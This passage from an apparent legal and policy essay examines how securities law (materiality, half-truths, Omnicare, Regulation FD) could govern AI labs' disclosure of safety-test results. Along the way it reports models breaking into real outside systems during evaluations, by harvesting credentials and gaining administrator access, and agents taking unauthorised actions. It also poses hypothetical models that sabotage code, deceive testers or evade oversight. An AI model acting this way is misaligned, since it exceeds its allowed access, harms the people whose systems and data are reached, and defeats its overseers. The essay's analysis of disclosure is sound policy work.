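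Anthropic said that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) notes that the company also faces uncapped liability for certain third-party claims under some of its agreements with outside model evaluators. Without enough insurance, victims would depend on the company's own money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's funds before the offering at $131 billion, about an eighth of the trillion-dollar harm in the example. Anthropic might raise more, but it would be a bad time to sell shares after a disaster of that size.

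The filing reports some evaluation results, including that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Mills reports that in one case a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that people had already circumvented its safeguards. It matters that Anthropic described these as past events, because a company can mislead investors by presenting past events as hypothetical.

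An investor learns from these disclosures that a model broke into a real system, but would need the number of runs, the tools and the test instructions to estimate how often this might happen again. The investor test does not clearly require that detail, because someone deciding whether to buy shares may need to know only that the problem is real and could become expensive. Judging whether the model is safe to use requires the failure rate.

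Anthropic amended the filing twice as its view of one threshold changed. In the first amendment, dated 2 November, it said it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The definition concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Yet in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the system card is about one model and the amendment is about where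 the company's research is heading.

Investors therefore learned about an important safety judgment ten days before the offering closed, which is a success for securities disclosure. The case may be unusually favourable, though, because Anthropic had warned the public about its own technology for years and a company selling shares for the first time has strong legal reasons to be thorough.

### Costs to everyone else

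Mills calls Anthropic's filing an unusually candid warning, but Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both have a point. Anthropic disclosed far more than companies usually do, but 69,800 words on subjects ranging from cloud contracts to human extinction is quite close to the excess of information that the Supreme Court worried about in *TSC*.

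Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes a more basic criticism. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), he observes that the prospectus presents catastrophic risk, job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to Anthropic, and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. The prospectus even treats the company's candour as a possible cost, warning that people may use Anthropic's public statements about AI risk against it in court.

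This description is fair, but Anthropic is hardly to blame, because a prospectus exists to inform people buying shares. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harms to other people. For overreliance, the company would have to say who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

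Chakravorti draws on a register of 103 AI risks he assembled with Oxfam. Some of his examples do not apply well to Anthropic. He mentions people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, but the Dutch authorities were using it before Anthropic existed. The Kenyan workers he cites were labelling toxic content for OpenAI. Readers of a statement built on these examples would learn about the history of AI but rather little about Anthropic's latest model. The proposal would be stronger if it required a company to report what its own tests found about harm to outsiders.

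Anthropic's legal form gives the idea some support. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and the company's stated public benefit. Delaware law requires such a corporation to report periodically on how it has served those people. However, the report goes to shareholders, and only they can sue to enforce the balancing duty. A Public Risk Statement would need a different enforcer, one that could also reach labs with an ordinary corporate charter.

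### What should trigger an AI report

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) would nevertheless base AI reporting on what matters to investors. They want the SEC to issue guidance on which AI incidents are material, add an AI item to Form 8-K and a standing AI section to the annual report, and keep bringing cases over misleading AI claims. They define an incident as a development from the use of AI that meaningfully affects the business. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage, an error that the company must put right for its customers, and sudden loss of access to another company's model. A company would have to report a model change only if it meaningfully affected operations, customers, compliance or financial results.

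They prefer this to capability thresholds, which they consider arbitrary and abstract, because courts, boards and investors already understand materiality. They also note, correctly, that people who work on AI risk accept *Basic*'s method of weighing probability against magnitude. But those people usually include everyone's losses in the magnitude, while the proposal includes only losses that reach the company.

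Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Two-thirds of the filings with enough text to classify were positive in tone, and safety rarely came up. A small language model did the classifying, so the proportion is approximate. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies need a dedicated place to report AI incidents. But the figures also suggest that companies left to decide for themselves what is important mostly report good news, and a new item on the form would not change that by itself.

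For evaluations, the most useful part of the proposal is a list of warning signs that companies would have to report to their lawyers, including unusual changes in how often a model produces harmful output or is jailbroken. A lawyer would then have to consider whether the change was material, which is better than leaving the figure with the testing team. However, the signs depend on a historical baseline, which a new kind of model may not have.

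The main alternatives to investor materiality are the catastrophic-risk definitions in state law and labs' own thresholds. The table gives a rough judgment of which results each would cover.

| Result | Investor materiality | Statutory catastrophic risk | Lab's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A costly flagship model barely beats its predecessor | Probably | No | No |
| A model becomes able to help build a biological weapon | Perhaps, if it delays sales or alarms customers | Probably | Yes, if the lab has set one |
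| Testers break the safeguards on that model | Perhaps, if the lab has advertised them or must withdraw the model | Probably | Perhaps not, since the model's ability is unchanged |
| AI doubles the pace of a lab's research | Probably | Not by itself | Yes, at Anthropic |
| A model makes thousands of small frauds easier | Only if the lab would pay for them | No, since no single incident is large enough | Only if the lab has set one for fraud |

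The statutory definition sets minimum figures for casualties and damage, which makes it look the most precise, but it does not specify how likely the harm must be. That depends on the word "material", which California's lawmakers took from securities law without its reasonable investor or anyone else to judge what qualifies. A 1 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people surely qualifies, but a 0.01 per cent chance might not. The lab makes the first judgment, using tests it chose itself.

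A capability threshold avoids this problem because testers only have to decide whether the model can do something, not estimate how many people might die. That makes it the earliest of the triggers and the closest to what an evaluation measures. But it can still be vague, as Anthropic's threshold for faster research shows. Nobody can rerun the company's past year without AI to see how much slower it would have been, and whether the threshold had been met also depended on whether Anthropic was judging its current model or its future ones. Anthropic chose the stricter reading, but another lab could have waited for a model that plainly met the definition and reported nothing in the meantime.

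Labs can also set thresholds too high, or revise them when a model comes close. Investor materiality is harder to manipulate because the company does not write the definition. If the share price falls sharply when the withheld information becomes public, that is also evidence that investors cared about it. Under this standard, a lab can still persuade itself that a danger is remote or that someone else would pay for the damage, and if the danger never materialises, no fall in the share price will show that the lab was wrong.

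For disappointing results, securities law's test of what is material to investors needs little change. Investors bear most of the loss when a model fails commercially, and a listed lab is already subject to the test. For alarming results, the best starting point is a set of capability thresholds, provided that a regulator sets minimum thresholds and a lab cannot loosen its own after seeing a score. California already requires large developers to describe their thresholds in their safety frameworks, so this would be a fairly modest change. The rule would also need a separate trigger for broken safeguards, which capability thresholds can miss.

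No list will cover every danger that testers find, so a rule would also need a general standard, and securities law offers a good model. *TSC* defines importance by reference to a shareholder deciding how to vote. An AI rule could require a lab to report any result that a reasonable safety regulator would probably consider important in deciding whether to investigate a model or restrict its use. The regulator would weigh probability against magnitude, as in *Basic*, but would count harm to everyone. A 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in harm would then count as $10 billion, regardless of the lab's size, insurance or solvency.

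This standard would be vaguer than the investor version, at least at first. Courts have decades of cases about what investors consider important, and share prices to check their guesses against. Regulators have neither for AI. They could partly make up for this by publishing anonymised examples of results they did and did not want reported, much as the SEC's staff did for small accounting errors. Until there are enough examples, labs will probably report too much, and a regulator with a small staff could receive more trivial results than it can review.

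## When silence about an internal test becomes fraud

US securities law imposes no general duty to reveal important facts as they arise, so a company can lawfully keep a material test result secret. The Supreme Court wrote in *Basic* that "[s]ilence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". A lab can therefore often say nothing when its unreleased model fails a safety test, but it takes on much more legal risk once it starts to describe the model's safety.

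### What an investor has to prove

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements of material fact and the omission of a material fact if leaving it out makes something the speaker said misleading. The rule covers private labs as well as listed ones. In 2018 the SEC used it against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million while greatly exaggerating how many tests its own analyser could run.

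FindLaw's *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, a 2025 ruling on driverless cars, lists six things an investor must show to prove securities fraud. Suppose a lab tells investors that its safeguards have withstood every attack, although its own testers broke them last week. The investor must show that the statement was false or misleading about a material fact, and that the lab made it with scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness. The statement must be connected with the purchase or sale of a security, and the investor must have relied on it. The investor must have lost money, and the deception must have caused the loss, usually because the share price fell when the truth came out.

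Scienter is often the hardest element to prove. The complaint must contain specific facts that make fraud at least as plausible as any innocent explanation, and Congress generally bars investors from demanding internal documents until the complaint meets that standard. Investors therefore depend heavily on former employees, leaks and official investigations to learn what a company's tests showed. Reliance is easier to show when the company is listed, because courts usually presume that the market price reflected the false statement. An investor in a private lab normally has to show that the statement itself influenced the decision to buy.

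These requirements exclude most of the people a dangerous model could harm. Since 1975 the Supreme Court has allowed only people who bought or sold securities to sue under the rule, so a hospital that loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack has no claim under it. And if news of a dangerous ability pushes the share price up, the people who bought earlier have lost nothing. The SEC, by contrast, does not have to prove reliance or loss, and under the 1933 Act it can bring some fraud cases for negligence alone.

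### Silence and half-truths

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a company's silence about a serious threat to its business. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a fuel oil that is typically about 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency decided to cap the sulphur in ship fuel at 0.5 per cent from 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell 41 per cent. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to report the cap as a known trend, and that breaking this duty was enough for a fraud claim.

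The Court unanimously disagreed. An investor suing over misleading statements under Rule 10b-5 must identify something the company said that the omission made misleading. A pure omission, where the company says nothing on the subject, is not enough, even if another rule required the company to speak. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

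The SEC can still take action against a company that breaks its reporting rules. Investors can also sue under section 11 of the 1933 Act, without proving scienter, if a registration statement, such as the one Anthropic filed for its share offering, omits a material fact that the rules require. If a listed lab left a required item out of its annual report, the SEC could therefore take action, but investors could sue for fraud only if the omission made the rest of the report misleading.

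### Opinions and the tests behind them

Many safety claims are opinions, such as "we believe the model is safe to release". The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug makers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion, or what it knew at the time, that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Investors can expect that the opinion "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession" (the Court, quoted by the law firm Proskauer).

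The Court's examples carry over easily to evaluations. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful could mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. It would not have to mention that one junior lawyer disagreed with more senior colleagues. People who read that a lab believes its model is safe would presumably expect the lab to have tested something close to the final version and the results to have broadly supported the claim, but they would not expect every tester to have agreed.

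*Omnicare* leaves companies a lot of room, as the Second Circuit's *In re Sanofi Securities Litigation* (2016) shows. The case involved investors in Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug. Patients in the trials knew which drug they were taking, which could bias the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) privately raised concerns about this with the drug's owners as early as 2002. In March 2010 it told Genzyme, which then owned the drug, that the problem would cause "serious difficulties in interpreting the results", and in 2011 it called the lack of blinding "a major concern".

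Sanofi bought Genzyme in 2011 and paid its shareholders partly in securities whose value depended on the drug's success, especially on whether the FDA approved it by 31 March 2014. Genzyme put the chance of approval by then at 90 per cent, and Sanofi's chief executive later called the data "nothing short of stunning". Investors sued because the companies had not told them about the FDA's criticism. When the FDA published that criticism in November 2013, the securities fell from $2.00 to $0.77. Sanofi announced the next month that the FDA had rejected the drug. The FDA approved it in November 2014, too late for the payment tied to the March deadline.

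The investors lost. According to Justia's *In re Sanofi Sec. Litig* (2016), the court considered their sophistication and the FDA's publicly stated preference for double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor researchers know who is taking which drug. It also found no conflict between the FDA's comments and Sanofi's statements. The FDA had said it might accept the trials if the drug's effect was extremely large, so Sanofi could know about the criticism and still honestly expect approval. Akin Gump's *Second Circuit Upholds Sanofi Dismissal Despite Omnicare* adds that an opinion is not necessarily misleading just because the company knows some facts that weigh against it.

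A lab could cite this case in its defence if outside evaluators had criticised its methods and it published an optimistic safety claim without mentioning the criticism. But the court's reasoning fits AI less well than drugs. Investors in drug companies know what kind of trial the FDA prefers and expect companies to argue with the agency for years. American law prescribes no comparable method for AI evaluations, so the reader of a system card has much less reason to suspect any criticism.

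### Risks that had already happened

Companies routinely warn investors that something bad "could" happen, but such a warning can mislead if it has already happened. In March 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would immediately attract regulators' interest. Google's parent, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed, and those risk factors described such problems only as possibilities. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that investors had plausibly alleged that the reports were misleading. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to settle the case for $350 million.

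Facebook warned in its 2016 annual report that outsiders could misuse its users' data, though it had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors' claims over this statement proceed. It held that the warning could be misleading even if Facebook did not yet know how badly the misuse would hurt its business. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

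Other courts have been more lenient. Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, had not told investors that some of its chicken in China had tested positive for drug residues. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the company in 2015, partly because it thought investors read risk warnings to learn what might happen, not what has already happened.

The Ninth Circuit's approach is better for AI, and it applies in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. If a lab has caught a model deceiving its testers and then warns only that models "may" do this, readers will think the danger is more remote than it is. Anthropic's prospectus avoided this mistake by describing its models' break-ins as past events. The rule needs a limit, because over thousands of test runs a model will do almost anything at least once. One ambiguous transcript should not make every later warning that models "may"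 deceive fraudulent, and the materiality requirement should normally prevent that.

### Reassurance after an accident

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. An internal safety review concluded that the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, posed an ongoing safety issue, and Boeing began to redesign the software. A month after the crash, Boeing vouched for the plane's safety in a press release and highlighted parts of an official report that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance had contributed. Boeing did not mention the review's conclusion or the redesign. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million, to settle SEC charges that they had negligently misled investors. They neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

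Boeing's press release is probably the best precedent for a lab that reassures the public while it is still repairing a broken safeguard. Boeing could report what investigators had found about the pilots, but it could not use those facts to suggest that nothing was wrong with the plane. Similarly, a lab would not have to publish a vulnerability before fixing it, but it would have to stop calling the safeguard reliable.

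The General Motors ruling concerns what executives at Cruise, GM's driverless-car subsidiary, told investors and journalists. They called the cars "fully driverless" and "Level 4", a term from a published engineering standard, and one said they kept "the human out of the loop". According to the investors' complaint, remote operators directed the cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and the cars often stalled in traffic.

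The judge found that "fully driverless" was not false, because GM and Cruise had explained that it meant no driver in the car, and Cruise had disclosed its use of remote operators. But "Level 4" could be false, because the standard requires the automated system to do all the driving in the conditions it is designed for, and to stop the car safely when something goes wrong. The judge also dismissed the claim over statements that the cars were safer than human drivers, because the investors had offered no figures for human drivers. A lab that says it has met a named security standard is likewise making a claim that a court can check, while "our safest model yet" is harder to challenge if outsiders cannot test the earlier models.

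Which executives had to answer the "Level 4" claims depended largely on the internal reports they received. Cruise's later chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer regularly saw safety assessments and monthly figures on remote operation, so the judge found it plausible that they had at least recklessly disregarded the truth. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, sat on Cruise's board and received quarterly reports, but the complaint did not show that she knew the facts that contradicted "Level 4". Unfortunately, this gives executives a reason not to read their company's test results.

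On 2 October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The complaint alleges that Vogt and other executives knew about the dragging within hours. Cruise nevertheless told journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and investors allege that Vogt circulated a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise publicly admitted the dragging on 24 October, when California suspended its permit. The judge let the fraud claims over these statements proceed against Vogt and Cruise.

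*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn of the law firm Cooley, 2026) argues that the court measured Cruise's public statements against its regulatory record, and that courts may do the same with reports filed under the new AI laws. The prediction is reasonable, but the ruling supports it less than the paper suggests. The judge relied mainly on a law firm's investigation report, which Cruise itself released, and noted that Cruise had withheld the full video from some regulators too. Labs send their summaries of internal risks to state offices in confidence, so investors may not see them in time to use them in a complaint.

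The ruling is also relevant to labs whose own shares do not trade. Cruise was speaking to the press, but the judge found its statements sufficiently connected to trading in GM's shares because analysts would have used them to value GM. The judge cited an earlier case in which the technical information appeared in medical journals. A system card could qualify in the same way. A suit by Microsoft's shareholders over OpenAI's statements would be harder, though, because the Second Circuit ruled in 2022 that investors can sue only over statements about the company whose shares they bought.

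No court has found that Cruise committed fraud, since at this stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives because they had not made the surviving statements themselves, according to Bloomberg Tax's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), from GM's law firm Paul, Weiss, describes that decision as covering the GM defendants, which leaves out the claims against Cruise.

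### Promises about unfinished products

In June 2024 Apple announced AI upgrades to Siri, its voice assistant, and in March 2025 it delayed them indefinitely. South Korea's National Pension Service is leading a suit on behalf of investors. Its lawyers, Kessler Topaz, allege in *Apple, Inc* that Apple barely had a working prototype and had demonstrated the features with video mock-ups of technology that did not exist. According to 9to5Mac, Apple replies that there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that two of the features would take longer than expected. On 25 February 2026 Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. Both sides have since finished their written arguments, and no ruling had emerged by early December.

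iPhone buyers have done better so far. In July 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a separate $250 million settlement with them over the delay (MacDailyNews' *$250 million Siri delay settlement approved* (2026)), which could pay up to $95 per device, as Miller (2026), in *Apple Siri settlement*, explains. Customers do not need to show that a share price fell, and many consumer protection claims do not require proof of intent. For exaggerated claims about a finished AI product, consumer law may therefore be the more useful tool.

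The investors face difficulty partly because securities law gives extra protection to forecasts. Congress created a safe harbour in 1995 because companies feared a lawsuit whenever a prediction failed. It protects a forecast if the company identifies it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The safe harbour can cover "We expect to release this next year" but not "We have a working version", because the second statement describes the present.

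The safe harbour is also limited to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act, and to companies that already file reports with the SEC. It doesn't protect a private lab, although courts have a similar doctrine of their own. Congress also excluded initial public offerings, so the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus did not qualify, but the company's later ones can. A warning is hardly meaningful if the company presents a problem as possible when it has already occurred.

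### System cards and the AI statutes

The table applies these rules to some invented statements, assuming that the undisclosed fact is material and that the lab's executives know it.

| What the lab publishes | What it leaves out | Is it misleading under Rule 10b-5? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about sabotage | The model sabotaged code in a test | Probably not, because this is a pure omission |
| "We tested the model extensively for sabotage" | The same result | Probably, because readers would assume that it passed |
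| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | One of thirty testers disagrees | Probably not |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | The whole testing team advised against release | Probably |
| "Future models may try to evade oversight" | The current model has already done so | Probably, at least in the Ninth Circuit |
| "We expect the next model to be more reliable" | An early checkpoint is less reliable | Perhaps not, if more training could still fix it |

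A system card can also become misleading after publication. Suppose a lab accurately reports that nobody has broken its safeguards, and testers break them a month later. Courts usually judge a statement by what the company knew at the time, and they disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made. The lab would face more legal risk if it repeated the claim to investors the week after the break.

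California's SB 53 bans false statements more broadly than Rule 10b-5 in some ways. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its published safety framework. The state does not need to prove intent or find an investor who lost money. The ban exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can violate it.

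New York's RAISE Act will require confidential risk summaries and reports of critical safety incidents from January 2027. Pao and colleagues note that the Act explicitly prohibits materially false or misleading summaries and reports. That prohibition matters because Cruise was accused of misleading regulators as well as the public. When a regulator receives a half-truth in confidence, journalists and rival firms can't point out what is missing.

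California's ban applies only to statements, so it does not make silence about a bad result unlawful. The statements must also be about catastrophic risk or the developer's safety framework. If a lab exaggerates how well its model writes software, its customers and investors will have to rely on older laws.

### Whether liability teaches labs to say less

Liability for half-truths gives a lab's lawyers a reason to cut detail. Pao and colleagues advise AI companies to use plain, non-technical language in public, because courts are less likely to measure it against a definition, and to check their statements for words such as "all" and "fully". They add that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A lab that took this advice too far might replace "testers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" with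 "we take safety seriously", which would lower its legal risk but give readers no useful information.

Evidence on whether shareholder suits make ordinary companies disclose more is mixed. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies gave investors less information after shareholders had sued them over disclosure. But *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) studied court rulings that made such suits easier or harder to bring, and found that companies published fewer earnings forecasts when the risk of a suit fell. Perhaps the threat of a suit encourages companies to release bad news early, before more people buy at an inflated price, while being sued makes them cautious. Neither study looked at safety tests, where a lab has more choice about whether to mention the subject at all.

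The Cruise ruling also supports vagueness less than it first appears to. Cruise won on the phrase "fully driverless" partly because it had openly described its remote operators. Similarly, under *Omnicare*, a company can usually protect an opinion by explaining its basis and disclosing the main evidence against it. Once a lab has decided to make a safety claim, liability gives it a good reason to include the bad results. The chilling effect is strongest on the earlier decision of whether to make the claim.

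The obvious remedy is a duty to report. SB 53 already requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and the RAISE Act will too once it takes effect, so developers can't stay completely silent about those results. A ban on half-truths then makes it risky to summarise only the favourable ones. Each rule is rather weak alone, because a lab could avoid the subject if it had no duty to report, or report selectively if it were allowed to mislead.

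Executives' incentive to stay ignorant needs its own remedy. Connecticut's new S.B. 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymised internal reports about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues warn companies that investors could use these summaries to show what executives knew. That is an advantage for the public, although staff may write more guarded reports if they expect a court to read them.

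The half-truth rule and *Omnicare*'s test for opinions would work well for AI with few changes. A regulator should be able to demand a correction without proving scienter or waiting for anyone to lose money, because the aim is to give people accurate information before they rely on a model. Intent should matter mainly when the regulator decides on a penalty. Labs should also have to correct a published safety claim when a later test contradicts it, a duty securities law does not reliably impose.

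The safe harbour is worth adapting too. A lab that publishes its test conditions and its worst relevant results should not be liable merely because its forecast of the remaining risk turns out to be wrong. Private labs should have this protection as well as listed ones, since both need a reason to be candid. It should never cover a statement about what the tests have already found.

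## Selective disclosure and early sharing of results

A lab that reveals a result can still choose whom to tell first. The ban on half-truths covers only what a company says, so it doesn't stop the company from telling a favoured analyst days before everyone else. American companies often did this until 2000, when the SEC adopted Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") to stop selective disclosure, the practice of telling some outsiders material information before the public. AI labs also tell some outsiders first, often for better reasons, because a government tester or a software company may need to know about a dangerous model before anyone can misuse it.

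### How Regulation FD works

In the late 1990s many companies warned analysts and large investors about coming earnings, letting them trade before small shareholders heard the news. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted Regulation FD, also objects that managers could use information as a reward. An analyst who wrote a critical report might lose access to the next briefing.

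The rule applies only when certain people speak to certain listeners. The speaker must be a senior official, such as a director, executive or public relations officer, or someone else who regularly talks to market professionals or shareholders on the company's behalf. An engineer who breaches a duty to the company by leaking a test score to a friend at a hedge fund does not count as speaking for it. If an executive told the engineer to leak the score, the executive would be responsible.

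The SEC's *Regulation FD* (2000) applies only when the listener is a broker, an investment adviser or fund manager, an investment fund, or a shareholder who is likely to trade on the news. The SEC first proposed to cover disclosures to any outsider, but companies objected that this would interfere with ordinary business. The final rule therefore lets a company brief a journalist, a supplier or a government agency without publishing anything, as long as the listener is not also in one of the covered groups.

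How quickly the company must publish depends on what the speaker knew. If the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was both material and nonpublic, the disclosure is intentional and the company must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure was a mistake, the company must publish as soon as reasonably practicable after a senior official learns of it, and within 24 hours or by the start of the next trading day on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. A company that discovers a mistake on Friday evening must therefore publish by Monday morning at the latest.

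A company may still share material information privately with people who owe it a duty of trust, such as its lawyers and bankers, and with anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The SEC reasoned that these people would be liable under insider trading law if they traded on the information. The original rule also exempted credit rating agencies, but Congress ordered the SEC to remove that exemption in 2010, and the current online version of the rule, eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, no longer contains it. The agencies can still receive private information if they agree to keep it confidential.

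Regulation FD applies only to companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC. It did not cover Anthropic when the company announced its Mythos model in April 2026, more than six months before it filed to sell shares to the public. A private lab can show unpublished test results to some investors and not others. A listed lab cannot do so without a confidentiality agreement, but it can still give results to a government institute, because the institute does not trade shares.

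### Two enforcement cases

Investors cannot sue under Regulation FD, so enforcement depends on the SEC. The first Regulation FD case to reach a federal court concerned Siebel Systems, a software company. On 30 April 2003 the chief financial officer, Kenneth Goldman, told institutional investors at two private events that business activity was "good" and that the list of prospective sales was "building" and "growing", according to Quimbee's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Siebel Systems, Inc*. The SEC argued that this was more positive than the company's public statements.

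Judge Daniels dismissed *S.E.C. v. Siebel Systems, Inc* (2005) because he found no material difference between the private and public statements. He criticised the SEC for examining every word, down to verb tenses. According to Mondaq, he thought this scrutiny would require company spokespeople to "become linguistic experts" and might discourage them from speaking at all.

The SEC did much better against AT&T. In early 2016, smartphone sales were falling faster than analysts expected, and AT&T was about to miss analysts' revenue forecasts for the third quarter in a row. According to the SEC's 2021 complaint, which NYU Law quotes, three investor relations executives called analysts at about 20 firms individually and gave them AT&T's projected and actual results. The analysts then lowered their forecasts. Debevoise (2022) notes that the executives allegedly presented some internal results as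 public estimates, and that AT&T's training materials had labelled revenue and smartphone sales data as material.

In September 2022 a judge refused to decide the case for either side without a trial. AT&T settled that December for $6.25 million, which Kramer Levin calls the largest Regulation FD penalty up to then, and the executives paid $25,000 each. None of them admitted or denied the allegations. AT&T's revenue in 2016 was about $164 billion, so the penalty equaled about twenty minutes of that year's revenue.

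An evaluation score is closer to AT&T's sales data than to Goldman's remarks. If a listed lab privately gave a fund manager an unreleased model's score, the lab's own safety framework could help show that the score was material, much as AT&T's training materials did for its sales data. A remark that the new model is "a big step up" would be harder to prosecute, although an investor might learn almost as much from it.

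### What the rule did to information

Critics of the proposal predicted that companies would find materiality so hard to judge that they would stop talking to analysts. *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) provided early evidence against this prediction. After the rule took effect in October 2000, companies published more forward-looking information about earnings, and the accuracy of analysts' forecasts did not reliably change. But *Who Is Afraid of Reg FD?* (Agrawal, Chadha and Chen, 2006) found that forecasts became less accurate and that analysts disagreed more with one another.

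The evidence that private tips became less common is stronger. *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2004) found that share prices moved 28 per cent less when analysts published their views after the rule than before it. This suggests that analysts had been passing on private information and now had less of it.

Regulation Fair Disclosure seems to have hurt small companies. On average, they lost 17 per cent of the analysts covering them, while large companies gained 7 per cent, according to Gomes, Gorton and Madureira in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (2007). Small companies also had to pay more to raise money. A similar rule for AI would probably be hardest on small developers, whose public announcements attract less attention than those of OpenAI or Google.

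These before-and-after comparisons are less convincing than the mining study, because the rule applied to all American reporting companies at once, just as the technology bubble was collapsing. In *Re-examining the Effects of Regulation Fair Disclosure* (2006), Francis, Nanda and Wang compared American companies with foreign companies listed in the United States, which are exempt from the rule. Most measures changed about as much in both groups, but analysts' reports on the American companies became less informative. In a 2013 review of the academic literature, Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson took the broadly similar view that the rule had reduced selective disclosure but also somewhat reduced the flow of information.

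Regulation FD exempted rating agencies, and Jorion, Liu and Shi, in *Informational Effects of Regulation FD* (2005), found that share prices reacted more strongly to rating changes after the rule. The agencies still had access to private information that other analysts had lost, so their announcements contained more news. An AI evaluator with exclusive early access would have similar influence, so it matters when and how it publishes its findings.

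### Who hears about a model early

Labs give government institutes and outside evaluators early access mainly so that they can test the model. Before announcing Mythos, Anthropic gave it to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that when testing happens before a launch, the lab can still change its safeguards in response to what the testers find.

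Evaluators sometimes receive documents too. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave METR "pre-existing internal materials" and answered its questions when METR reviewed a report on sabotage risk. They also suggest giving commercially sensitive details, such as how a new model is related to older ones, to regulators and auditors first and publishing them after a short delay.

This access is usually voluntary, so a lab can withdraw it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Financial Times report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access. Weeks earlier, the institute's testers had caught Anthropic and OpenAI agents taking unauthorised actions. Anthropic has not explained its decision,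 and there is no public evidence that the institute's criticism caused it. OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. But a tester that depends on a lab's goodwill is in the same position as an analyst before Regulation FD, because it could lose access to the next model if it writes a critical report.

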